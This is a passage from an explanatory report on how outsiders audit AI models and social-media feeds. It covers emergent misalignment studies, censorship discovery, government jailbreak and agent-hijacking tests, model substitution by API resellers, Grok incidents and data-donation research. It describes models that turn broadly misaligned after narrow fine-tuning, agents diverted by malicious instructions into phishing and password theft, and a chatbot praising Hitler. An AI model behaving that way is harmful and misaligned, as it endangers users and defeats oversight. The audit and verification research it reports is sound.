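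Models may also learn to behave badly in general more easily than they learn to behave badly on one subject. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, tried to train models to behave badly only on the subject of the training data, and succeeded only after adding a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. Without the penalty, general misalignment fitted the training data better and was more stable when the researchers disturbed the model.

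Misalignment can be harder to reverse than it first appears. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model and even protect it from the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again.

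### Tools that search without a suspect

To calculate a direction, a researcher must already know which behaviour to look for. A sparse autoencoder can suggest patterns that nobody has specified. It is a separate neural network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large stock of recurring patterns, called features:

activation ≈ constant + a₁ × feature 1 + a₂ × feature 2 + …

Training forces nearly all the amounts (a₁, a₂ and so on) to be zero for any one token, so a researcher can look at the few active features and try to work out what each represents from the texts that activate it.

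In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers used this method to study emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect did not depend on code, since training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also caused it. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

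The researchers then compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning. From 2.1 million, they selected the 1,000 that had become most active, and from those the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. One feature, called the "toxic persona", had the largest effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found other features that had become less active, and restoring some of these also made the models behave better.

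The company was studying its own model, so these findings are not an independent audit. Outsiders could repeat the fine-tuning but could not inspect the features. The table groups the steps by the kind of access they used.

| Step | Access |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and questioning it | OpenAI's fine-tuning service |
| Repeating the experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder | Downloaded weights |
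| Finding directions and attention heads in small Qwen models | Downloaded weights |
| Removing directions during training | Downloaded weights and full control of the training process |
| Finding the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o | OpenAI's internal access to the weights and some of the pre-training data |

Training sparse autoencoders for a whole model is expensive, so even researchers with open weights may not be able to make their own. Google has published ready-made ones for its open-weight Gemma models. The latest set covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*.

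Gemma Scope 2 includes sparse autoencoders for every layer and tools that follow patterns across several layers. It covers both the base and chat models, so outsiders can compare the two. Google DeepMind's team also offers a browser demonstration and a tutorial, but it acknowledged in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority. Outsiders also depend on Google's choices about which models to cover, and they cannot apply the Gemma tools directly to a Qwen or Llama model.

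### Finding the topics a model refuses to discuss

Audits of censorship usually start from a list of sensitive questions, so they can find only what the auditors already suspect. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, designed a program that builds the list from the model itself. It works in a loop:

1. The program writes the opening words of the model's own reply, as if the model had begun to list topics it must avoid, and lets it continue.
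2. It removes topics that are already on the list.
3. It has the model write six requests for help with each new topic and then tries to get answers to them. If the model refuses at least half the time, the topic goes on the list and becomes a starting point for another round.

The third step is essential because a model may make up forbidden topics when a program forces it to list some. The first step is always possible with downloaded weights. Anthropic's API also allowed it when the researchers tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, but most popular APIs, including OpenAI's, did not.

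Rager and colleagues first tried the method on Tulu 3 8B, a model whose safety-training data is public, so they could check the results against 36 topics from that data. The method found 83% of the topics, only slightly more than the 77% found by asking the model directly.

The program was much more useful with DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek fine-tuned for reasoning. Asking this model directly did not reveal which political topics it avoided, but the program found that it refused requests about Taiwan and Tibet, human rights, COVID-19 and the Chinese political system, among other subjects. Llama 3.3 70B did not refuse these topics, so the refusals probably came from DeepSeek's fine-tuning. The researchers could not tell whether DeepSeek had intended the refusals, since a model can also learn them indirectly from its training data.

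R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but when it refused, it almost always left the reasoning empty. To test whether skipping the reasoning caused the censorship, the researchers forced the model to skip it on 100 harmless questions. The model refused only three. Skipping the reasoning made a refusal somewhat more likely but was rarely enough to cause one.

R1's reasoning also contains information that its final answers leave out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 99 frequently censored topics and counted relevant keywords in the model's reasoning and in its final answers. In nearly every case, the reasoning contained more of these keywords. Some of this gap may exist because the reasoning is often longer than the answer.

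Censorship can also differ between models from the same company. In *R1dacted* (2025), researchers gave DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, 10,030 prompts that tended to trigger censorship in R1. V3 censored its answers to about 13% of them. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because the researchers chose the prompts for their effect on R1.

### When the download and the service disagree

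DeepSeek's app can add filters and a system prompt that the downloaded model lacks. Auditing the download therefore cannot show everything the app's users would experience, and a refusal in the app does not prove that the weights contain the same restriction.

In one case, Rager and colleagues compared a download with a commercial service. The search company Perplexity had fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-70B to remove its political censorship and released the result as R1-1776. The full-precision version answered questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. A compressed version, which stored each weight in 8 bits to save memory, refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision version answered questions about.

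Perplexity's paid API showed similar censorship. One of its engineers confirmed that the company had checked the full-precision version during development but was serving a compressed one to customers. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Outsiders could find the likely cause because the open weights let them run both versions. From the API alone, customers could see only that a supposedly uncensored model was refusing to answer.

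### Government tests without the developer's permission

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models, which it could download without asking the developers. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. The main results appear in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*:

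- With a common technique for getting around safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- Agents based on that model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that tried to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, they sent phishing emails and stole passwords.
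- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

CAISI is independent of DeepSeek but not disinterested. The White House had instructed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the US commerce secretary presented the results as proof that American AI was superior and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The security comparison may also be uneven if the closed American models had filters that the downloaded DeepSeek models lacked.

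The next evaluation showed that censorship can depend on language, so an audit only in English can miss most of it. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, measured how often Moonshot AI's model agreed with Communist Party talking points. The model agreed an average of about 26% of the time in Chinese, similar to the most censored DeepSeek model, but 7% in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic.

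In 2026 CAISI turned to DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, DeepSeek's own figures put the model about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI's tests put it about eight months behind. The evaluators had chosen their tests in advance, and they reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure they were running the model correctly. The gap was much larger on the two tests whose questions were not public:

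| Test | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | No | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (programming) | No | 44% | 78% |

DeepSeek may have trained its model on public test questions or on similar ones, as the evidence about Qwen and MATH-500 suggests Alibaba did. But the non-public tests also measure different skills, and GPT-5.5 was already near the maximum score on two of the public ones, so we can't determine the cause from the table.

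CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented cloud hardware, which let it use its private questions without sending them to DeepSeek. In 2025 it reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests.

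## Does the published version match the one in use?

An audit of a published copy applies to the product in use only if the two match, and in several cases they have not. In April 2025 Meta entered one version of its Llama 4 model on a public leaderboard and released another. In 2024 researchers found that 11 of 31 paid services offering Llama models gave measurably different output from the weights Meta had published. Mismatches can also be accidental, like the errors in data that Facebook once gave researchers. Outsiders could measure the difference in both Llama cases because they had the weights. They have nothing similar for X's feed, and the outside check that Musk promised in July 2026 does not seem to have happened.

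### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

LMArena scores and ranks chatbots using votes from visitors, who compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, it appeared in second place with a score of 1417, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The programmer Simon Willison reported Llama 4's ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added a correction explaining that the ranked model was not the one people could download. Meta's announcement had credited the score to "an experimental chat version", a detail Willison had missed on first reading.

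LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and added the downloadable version to its site. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "customized" to appeal to human voters. LMArena also changed its rules. Meta did not deny using a special version, and its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel said "we experiment with all types of custom variants", according to *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, a copy of a report by The Verge.

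The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the released Maverick was in 32nd place on 12 April. The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models had nearly equal scores. On this kind of scale, a model with a 10-point lead over another should win only about 51% of the votes between them. The Decoder also noted that an older Qwen model ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Still, anyone who chose Maverick because it had come second was downloading a different model from the one that earned that rank.

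### Testing whether a service runs the published weights

Many people who use a large open-weight model pay a company to run it for them. To save money, the company may quantize the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, and customers may never find out. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a way to check:

1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts, such as 25 snippets of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
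2. The auditor collects about ten answers to each prompt from the service, and the same number from the published weights.
3. A program compares answers to the same prompt in pairs and measures their similarity by the share of positions where both have the same character.
4. The program then calculates how far apart the two sets are:

distance = similarity within the reference set + similarity within the service's set − 2 × similarity between the sets

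If the service runs the reference model, any two answers to a prompt should be about equally similar, whichever set they come from, and the distance should be close to zero. In an invented example, two reference answers match at 10% of positions on average, two service answers at 12%, and a reference answer and a service answer at 9%. The distance is 0.10 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.04.

Two sets of answers from the same model can be a small distance apart by chance. To see how large that distance could get, the researchers drew two sets of answers from the reference model, calculated the distance between them, and repeated this 1,000 times. They flagged a service only if its distance would be very unlikely if it were running the reference model.

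Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With ten answers per prompt, it typically detected quantization or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) about 77% of the time. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

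In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 services from nine companies. They accepted a match with either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version of Meta's weights, so that ordinary rounding would not count against a company. Each test cost a dollar or less.

| Company | Llama models tested | Models that differed from Meta's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
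| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra and Together.ai | 4 each | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. The paper discloses his role and says the team shared nothing with any of the companies before publication.

Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. The answers from Perplexity's version also varied less. When asked three times to continue an article that mentioned a book, it gave the same publisher and year each time, while Meta's weights produced different details.

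A service could be flagged even with the correct weights if it changed how it picks words. The researchers requested standard settings but could not see whether the services used them. A flagged service is also not necessarily worse, since larger distances were only moderately correlated with larger differences in coding scores.

### Fakes, false alarms and mixed traffic

Later research has focused on resellers, which offer access to many companies' models through one account. A reseller can charge for an expensive model and run a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a service that charged the official price for GPT-5 but returned answers matching those of GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open-source model.

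It is harder to avoid accusing honest companies. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that a different system prompt or sampling setting can change a model's answers considerably, so a test may report a swapped model when only the settings have changed. *CertClaim* (2026) also points out the opposite risk, that a model fine-tuned from the advertised one may pass a test that looks for the closest match because it still resembles the advertised model more than any other.

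One approach uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the model tends to repeat the same wrong answers. *KBF* (2026) tried this on 16 services and detected all 155 substitutions, with no false alarms on 16 honest controls. Sixteen controls are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a test that wrongly flagged 17% of honest services would still clear all 16 about one time in twenty.

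A company can also send only some requests to a cheaper copy. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of questions an auditor then needs:

questions = ln(1/δ) ÷ (ε × q)

Here ε is the share of requests that go to the copy, q is the chance that any one of the copy's answers reveals it, and δ is the risk of missing the copy that the auditor will accept. With q at 10% and δ at 5%, an auditor needs about 60 questions if half the requests go to the copy, but about 600 if one in twenty does. The value of q depends on the model and the questions. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites another study that found output tests unreliable when a company had quantized the model or replaced it for only some requests.

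For closed models, these tests can only compare a reseller's service with the developer's own. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare OpenAI's service with the weights of GPT-5. An outsider can compare the service's answers this month with last month's, which may show that something changed but not what is running.

### Tracing one model's descent from another

Outsiders can also use weights to investigate whether a company built its model from someone else's. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so a copy's weights stay close to the original's. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers, and their weights do not match. The comparison is harder if the suspected copier has trained the model for much longer, rearranged its parts or changed its size.

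Outputs provide weaker clues. Gao and colleagues compared the answers of 13 models and found that models in the same family, such as Llama, usually gave more similar answers than models of the same size from different families. The researchers suggest that shared training data explains this, so similar answers alone do not show that one model descends from another.

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its open-weight Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The two models differ in size and design, so the group could not compare them weight by weight. Instead, it measured how much the weights in the attention mechanism varied within each layer, and compared how that variation changed from the first layer to the last in each model. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. The group took this as evidence that Huawei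 had not trained the model from scratch.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had built its model by continuing to train another company's. The lab said it had developed the model independently on Huawei's Ascend chips and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

The correlation does not prove copying. It reduces each layer to a few summary numbers, and developers who use similar designs and training methods could get similar patterns. A convincing test would also need to show that unrelated models reliably score much lower. Huawei could answer the accusation more fully by releasing early checkpoints, since a model trained from scratch should start with random weights rather than Qwen's.

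### Grok's published prompts

xAI publishes system prompts for its Grok chatbot and for the @grok account, which answers people's questions on X. It began doing so in May 2025, after the account had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company said that someone had changed the account's prompt without authorisation.

Readers of the files found that xAI had told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authorities or media. In July 2025 they found a new instruction not to shy away from making politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok's account was praising Hitler, and xAI deleted the instruction.

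Many people therefore blamed that line. xAI said that an update to code upstream of the bot had brought outdated instructions back into use. If so, anyone who relied only on the published line found at most part of the cause.

Outsiders cannot tell whether a file in the repository is the complete prompt that xAI's servers send to the model. The live prompt had already differed from the approved one in May, after an unauthorised change. Users can ask a chatbot to print its instructions and compare them with the file, but the model may leave some out or make some up.

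### Grok Build

Grok Build, xAI's coding assistant, works with files on the user's own computer. In July 2026 people discovered that running it in a folder could upload the entire folder to xAI's cloud storage. According to *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026), one user reported that it had uploaded their passwords, private keys, photos and documents.

xAI said that it had kept data by default for most users during early testing, but had respected the choice of anyone who turned uploading off. It switched default retention off on 12 July and promised to delete what it had collected. On 15 July it published the program's code, which Willison measured at 844,530 lines.

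Willison found that code for uploading files was still there but seemed to be disabled. One function that had uploaded a user's session now returned only an error message. The code also included the assistant's system prompts. xAI had published the code without any earlier versions, so readers could not see how the uploading had developed.

The match is easier to check here than for X's feed because the program runs on the user's machine. Users can compile the published code, run that version and monitor what it sends over the internet. But they cannot use the code to check whether xAI deleted the files it already had or what its servers do with new requests.

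### Has anyone checked X's code?

On the day xAI released Grok Build's code, Musk promised to publish all of X's code "with no exceptions" after a security review. *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash* (Mullick, 2026) linked the promise to criticism of how Grok handled users' code. Musk also said X would invite outside reviewers to "confirm that the open source code is what is running" (The News International, *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'*, 2026).

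This was a new commitment. Musk's earlier promises had concerned what X would publish and how often, and Hutchinson (2026) recalled in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that X had not kept them. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *马斯克推动X全面开源* (2026) that Musk said on 25 July that both the release and the audit would come in August. By then, X had not named any auditors, described their procedure or said whether it would keep the public code up to date.

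The code X published on 13 August made the repository roughly 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot, but it covered only the For You feed and the systems that affect it. Neither Hutchinson's coverage of the release nor the quoted report mentioned outside reviewers. No account of a completed review appears to have come out by early December 2026.

Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, suggested that users give a language model the code and their own account data and ask it what affects their posts. The answer would describe the published code, whether or not X runs it. Several Slashdot readers objected that nobody could verify that the published code matched the code in use. One expected the general code to be genuine but doubted that it included every "lever" X can pull on the live system.

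It is useful to distinguish the code from its settings, because X would find it hard to invent hundreds of thousands of lines of working software but could easily change a few settings. Researchers can check Community Notes by re-running its algorithm, but to check the feed in the same way they would need the full ranking model, the live settings and a particular user's data.

### What proof would take

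To prove a match, X would have to show that its engineers built their program from the public source code, and that the same program runs on the machines that serve users.

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. Bekavac and Mayer identified the version of X's code they audited by a hash beginning c54bec0, so readers can check that they have the same files. But X could still be running a different version from the one it published.

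Reproducible builds provide the first link. Compiling source code into a runnable program often gives slightly different results each time, for example because the program includes the date. In a reproducible build, engineers remove such variations so that outsiders can compile the public code and check that their program has the same hash as the company's. Something similar may be possible for compressed models. *Broken on Arrival* cites work by Liu and Tsai, who tested whether outsiders could recreate published files exactly from the full-precision versions.

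Attested hardware can provide the second link. A chip hashes the software a machine has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key installed by the manufacturer. An outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with the one from the reproducible build. This works only if the manufacturer is trustworthy and nobody has tampered with the chip. The check also covers only the machines that take part, so a company could show auditors one server and send users to another. Users' own devices would have to check the signature on every connection to prevent that.

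AI companies could instead prove that they had calculated particular answers correctly. In one method, the company and the auditor agree on the seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The auditor can then run the same request on the reference weights and compare the answers directly. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts such checks with tests like Gao and colleagues', which compare only overall patterns. If the model were closed, someone the company trusts with the weights would have to do the comparison.

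A company can also supply a mathematical proof with an answer, which lets outsiders check the calculation without seeing the weights. Such proofs used to be far too slow. Gao and colleagues mention a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) kept the slowdown to the service below 1% by checking only a small share of requests.

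Auditors can detect model substitution by checking a small share of requests, provided the company cannot predict which ones they will choose. Suppose they check 1% at random, and every check of a substituted answer detects the substitution. If the company substitutes a cheaper model 500 times, its chance of escaping detection is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If it does so only ten times, it will probably escape detection.

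| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | Two people have identical files | Which files the company runs |
| Reproducible build | A program came from the public code | Whether the company's servers run that program |
| Attested hardware | A particular machine loaded that program | What other machines run, and any settings or data loaded later |
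| Re-running requests with the same seed | The reference model would give the same answers | What happened to requests nobody checked |
| Mathematical proofs for a sample of requests | The company used the agreed model for those answers | Whether the model is safe, and what happens to an answer before the user sees it |

X's production system can override the numbers in the code, so reviewers could confirm that every line matches and still not know how much a reply counts in the ranking. They would need to check the live settings and the ranking model too, and X would have to repeat the check whenever either changed. X could also publish a dated hash of each new version of the code and each new settings file. This would not prove that X was using those files, but it would stop X from later substituting different ones when an auditor asked what had been running on a given day.

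## What has donated user data revealed?

Donated records let outsiders study recommender systems and AI models that companies keep closed. Researchers have used them to show that Twitter's ranking algorithm favoured angry political posts, and that ChatGPT stores health details about its users without being asked to. They have also graded ChatGPT's answers to thousands of real health questions and read the conversations of people who became delusional while using chatbots. However, the records come from volunteers, and they show what a system gave those users but rarely show why it did so.

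### Two ways to donate data

In the first method, a user asks a company for a copy of their data. Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to one, and most large platforms now offer it as a download. Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, relied on this right to study TikTok. A donation took five steps:

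1. The user requested the file in TikTok's settings and waited a few days for it. It lists the videos the person watched and when each one started, along with likes, searches, comments and other records.
2. The user opened the file on the researchers' website. Software on the user's own device deleted profile details, private messages, IP addresses and purchases before it sent anything.
3. The user chose what else to leave out. Only the viewing history was compulsory.
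4. The user uploaded the rest and could fill in a survey.
5. The researchers looked up each video, because the file contains only its link.

The researchers paid donors $5 for their viewing history and up to $11 more for the optional records. The legal right to obtain this data is European, but TikTok also lets users elsewhere download it. About half of the donors lived in Africa and only 3% in Europe.

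In the second method, the user installs a browser extension, a small program that can read a web page as it loads. A downloaded file can cover years of activity from before the user knew that a researcher would see it, while an extension records nothing until it is installed. But an extension can capture posts that the user scrolled past, collect two versions of a feed at the same moment, or change the feed. It can't record activity in a phone app.

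Mozilla, which makes Firefox, ran two early browser extension projects on YouTube. For the first, published in 2021, volunteers reported videos they regretted watching, and 71% of those videos had come from YouTube's recommendations. The 71% figure does not measure how common such videos were, since volunteers reported only what bothered them.

The second project, in 2022, tested whether YouTube's controls work. Mozilla's extension added a button for rejecting a video. For some volunteers, the button triggered YouTube's "Not interested" control. For others, it triggered another control, such as "Don't recommend channel", and for a comparison group it did nothing. Mozilla then checked how often YouTube recommended similar videos. "Not interested" prevented about 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented about 43%.

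*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) studied the same question for TikTok's "Not Interested" control, using test accounts in the mobile app. The researchers point out that a control can have a measurable effect and still do much less than users expect, which seems to fit YouTube's 11%.

### TikTok viewing histories

Zannettou and colleagues collected the TikTok viewing histories of 347 people, covering 9.2 million video views between July 2020 and February 2022. TikTok's file does not record how long a person watched each video, so the researchers estimated this from the time between the start of one video and the start of the next. If a 40-second video started at 12:00:00 and the next at 12:00:18, the person would have watched for 18 seconds, or 45% of the video. They treated any gap longer than 105 seconds as a break.

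On average, donors watched about 107 TikTok videos on the first day of their records and more than 200 a day after 80 days of use. Their daily time on the app rose from 29 minutes to more than 50. They did not become more likely to finish a video, and left 55% of videos before the end. The researchers suggest that TikTok's algorithm optimizes for more time and more likes rather than for videos watched to the end.

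The histories can't confirm this, because people may also use an app more as it becomes a habit. Everyone in the study was still using TikTok, so it has no records from people who had lost interest and left. That probably makes rising use look more typical than it is.

The evidence about followed accounts is stronger. Over 120 days, donors went from following 40 accounts on average to 350, yet videos from those accounts stayed at about 10% of views. If TikTok simply showed people more videos from the accounts they followed, that share should have grown.

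Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, used the same histories to estimate how much of the feed TikTok had personalised. They labelled a video "exploit" if it matched an interest the user had already shown, for instance by sharing a hashtag with a video the user had recently liked. They labelled it "explore" if they found no such match. For any stretch of the feed, they then calculated:

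exploit fraction = videos labelled "exploit" ÷ all videos in that stretch

Between 30% and 50% of the first thousand videos were classed as "exploit". Videos can share popular hashtags by chance, so the researchers compared the results with a randomised feed and with the feeds of five bots that had fixed habits. For example, one bot skipped every video and another watched every video to the end.

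Liking videos and following accounts influenced personalisation the most. Vombatkere and colleagues note that an earlier bot study by Boeker and Urman also found these two signals important, but that *The Wall Street Journal* found watch time alone was enough to steer a bot's feed. Both findings can be true, because a bot that only lingers on videos gives the algorithm no other signal to use.

Findings about TikTok go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests with new accounts. Some results were similar to those of Vombatkere and colleagues, but others differed. For instance, following an account led to less personalisation than before, perhaps because TikTok had started showing new users a wider range of videos. Researchers still collect viewing histories. For *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), 100 people donated theirs, which covered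 between 170 and 450 days.

### Twitter's own experiment

When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with users who had the personalised feed. Outsiders could not have made this comparison. The researchers included Twitter employees and a paid consultant, so the study was not an independent audit.

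Twitter's records showed which tweets had appeared on each user's screen. From these, the researchers calculated:

amplification = (share of the personalised group that saw the tweets ÷ share of the chronological group that saw them) − 1

If 25% of the personalised group and 10% of the chronological group saw a party's tweets, the amplification would be 150%.

One study examined tweets from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, the main right-wing party received more amplification than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Germany, the difference could have been due to chance. Far-left and far-right parties generally received less amplification than moderate ones.

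Individual politicians' amplification had no clear connection with their party. This is compatible with the main result because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians each reach 10 people in the chronological group and 20 in a personalised group of the same size, so each has an amplification of 100%. If both reach the same people in each group, their party's amplification is also 100%. If they reach the same 10 people in the chronological group but their audiences in the personalised group don't overlap, the party reaches 40 people there and its amplification is 300%.

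An important weakness of the experiment was that people with chronological feeds still saw tweets that others had found through personalised ones. This probably made the two groups look more alike than they should have. Twitter's researchers also could not explain why the right gained more.

### What outsiders found on X

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two feeds for each participant, because outsiders cannot assign Twitter's users to a control group. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a Chrome extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalised feed. The extension covered the page while collecting them so that participants could not read the tweets early. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's API to collect the ten newest tweets from accounts each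 person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, which compare an effect with the normal variation between people's results. Tweets in the personalised feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Participants slightly preferred the personalised feed overall (0.06) but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (−0.18).

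The difference can't be due simply to some people following angrier accounts, because both feeds belonged to the same person. But the algorithm may have influenced whom each person followed over the years, which would have changed the chronological feed too.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets participants said they wanted. It was less angry and hostile, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Choosing tweets this way may therefore reduce anger but also show users fewer opposing views. The researchers published their data, and *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) used the collected feeds to study which accounts the algorithm made more visible.

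In August 2026 a Stanford-led team reported a mismatch between people's values and their X feeds. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used data from 715 American users, collected in September and October 2024. Participants completed a survey about 19 values, such as tolerance, humility and hedonism, and an extension collected their For You and Following feeds. The researchers scored the posts for the same values.

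Posts from accounts people followed tended to reflect their values, while the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values. Replies seem to be part of the reason. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, 404 Media reported, but people often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and those replies seemed to influence the algorithm strongly. This fits the formula Twitter published in 2023, in which replies counted far more than likes. X has not published the coefficients it used in late 2024, so outsiders cannot check this explanation directly.

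The mismatch was greater for Democrats. Epstein told 404 Media that this might be because X has more right-wing content, or because Democrats reply more often to posts they dislike. In an article on the South African site Stuff, the researchers wrote that the algorithm was most likely to amplify posts about tradition, rules and keeping society safe. A general tendency to amplify such posts could also make the mismatch larger for Democrats.

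Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes the participants as randomly selected. But the paper, as quoted by 404 Media, says the team used quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Quotas make a group of volunteers resemble the population in those three respects, but the group may still differ in others.

A newer approach uses AI agents instead of volunteers. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), the agents acted as left-leaning and right-leaning users of X. The For You feed contained 23.3% more right-leaning content than the Following feed and 6.1% less left-leaning content, though the second difference could be due to chance. The direction agrees with Twitter's own finding from 2020, but the agents only imitate how people behave.

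A browser extension can also let researchers run experiments on real users without the platform's help. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an extension intercepted participants' Facebook, X and Reddit feeds before they appeared. It sent the text of the first 50 to 100 posts or comments to the researchers' server, which reordered the feed and could add content. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five new ranking algorithms or to a control group. They report that it is possible to reduce polarisation without losing engagement.

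*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes experiments with 141 and 250 people in which participants chose the values they wanted to see more of, and software reordered their feeds to match.

The studies of X had very different access:

| Study | What the researchers could access | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues | Twitter's internal records and its long-running control group | Users with and without personalised ranking |
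| Milli and colleagues | Ten tweets from each volunteer's personalised feed, ten from Twitter's API, and survey answers | Two feeds for the same person |
| Epstein and colleagues | Volunteers' For You and Following feeds, and survey answers | The values in each feed and the values of its user |
| *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* | Feeds that X served to AI agents | The For You and Following feeds |
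| *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* | Posts on their way to volunteers' browsers, and the ability to reorder them | Randomly assigned ranking algorithms |

None of the outside teams had X's ranking model or its live settings.

### What people ask ChatGPT, and what it remembers

Researchers can use conversation logs to see how closed AI models behave with real users, who might ask questions a tester would never think of. WildChat is a large public collection of these logs. Its creators ran a chatbot service that sent users' messages to OpenAI's models through an API, and told users in advance that they would share the conversations. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) counted 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users in the largest version of WildChat.

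WildChat has two drawbacks for research on everyday use. About 95% of users had only one conversation, and people may behave differently when they know others will read what they write. Karnam and colleagues therefore asked people to donate their existing ChatGPT histories. They recruited 300 frequent users, half of them American and half European, and compared their histories with those of 300 frequent WildChat users:

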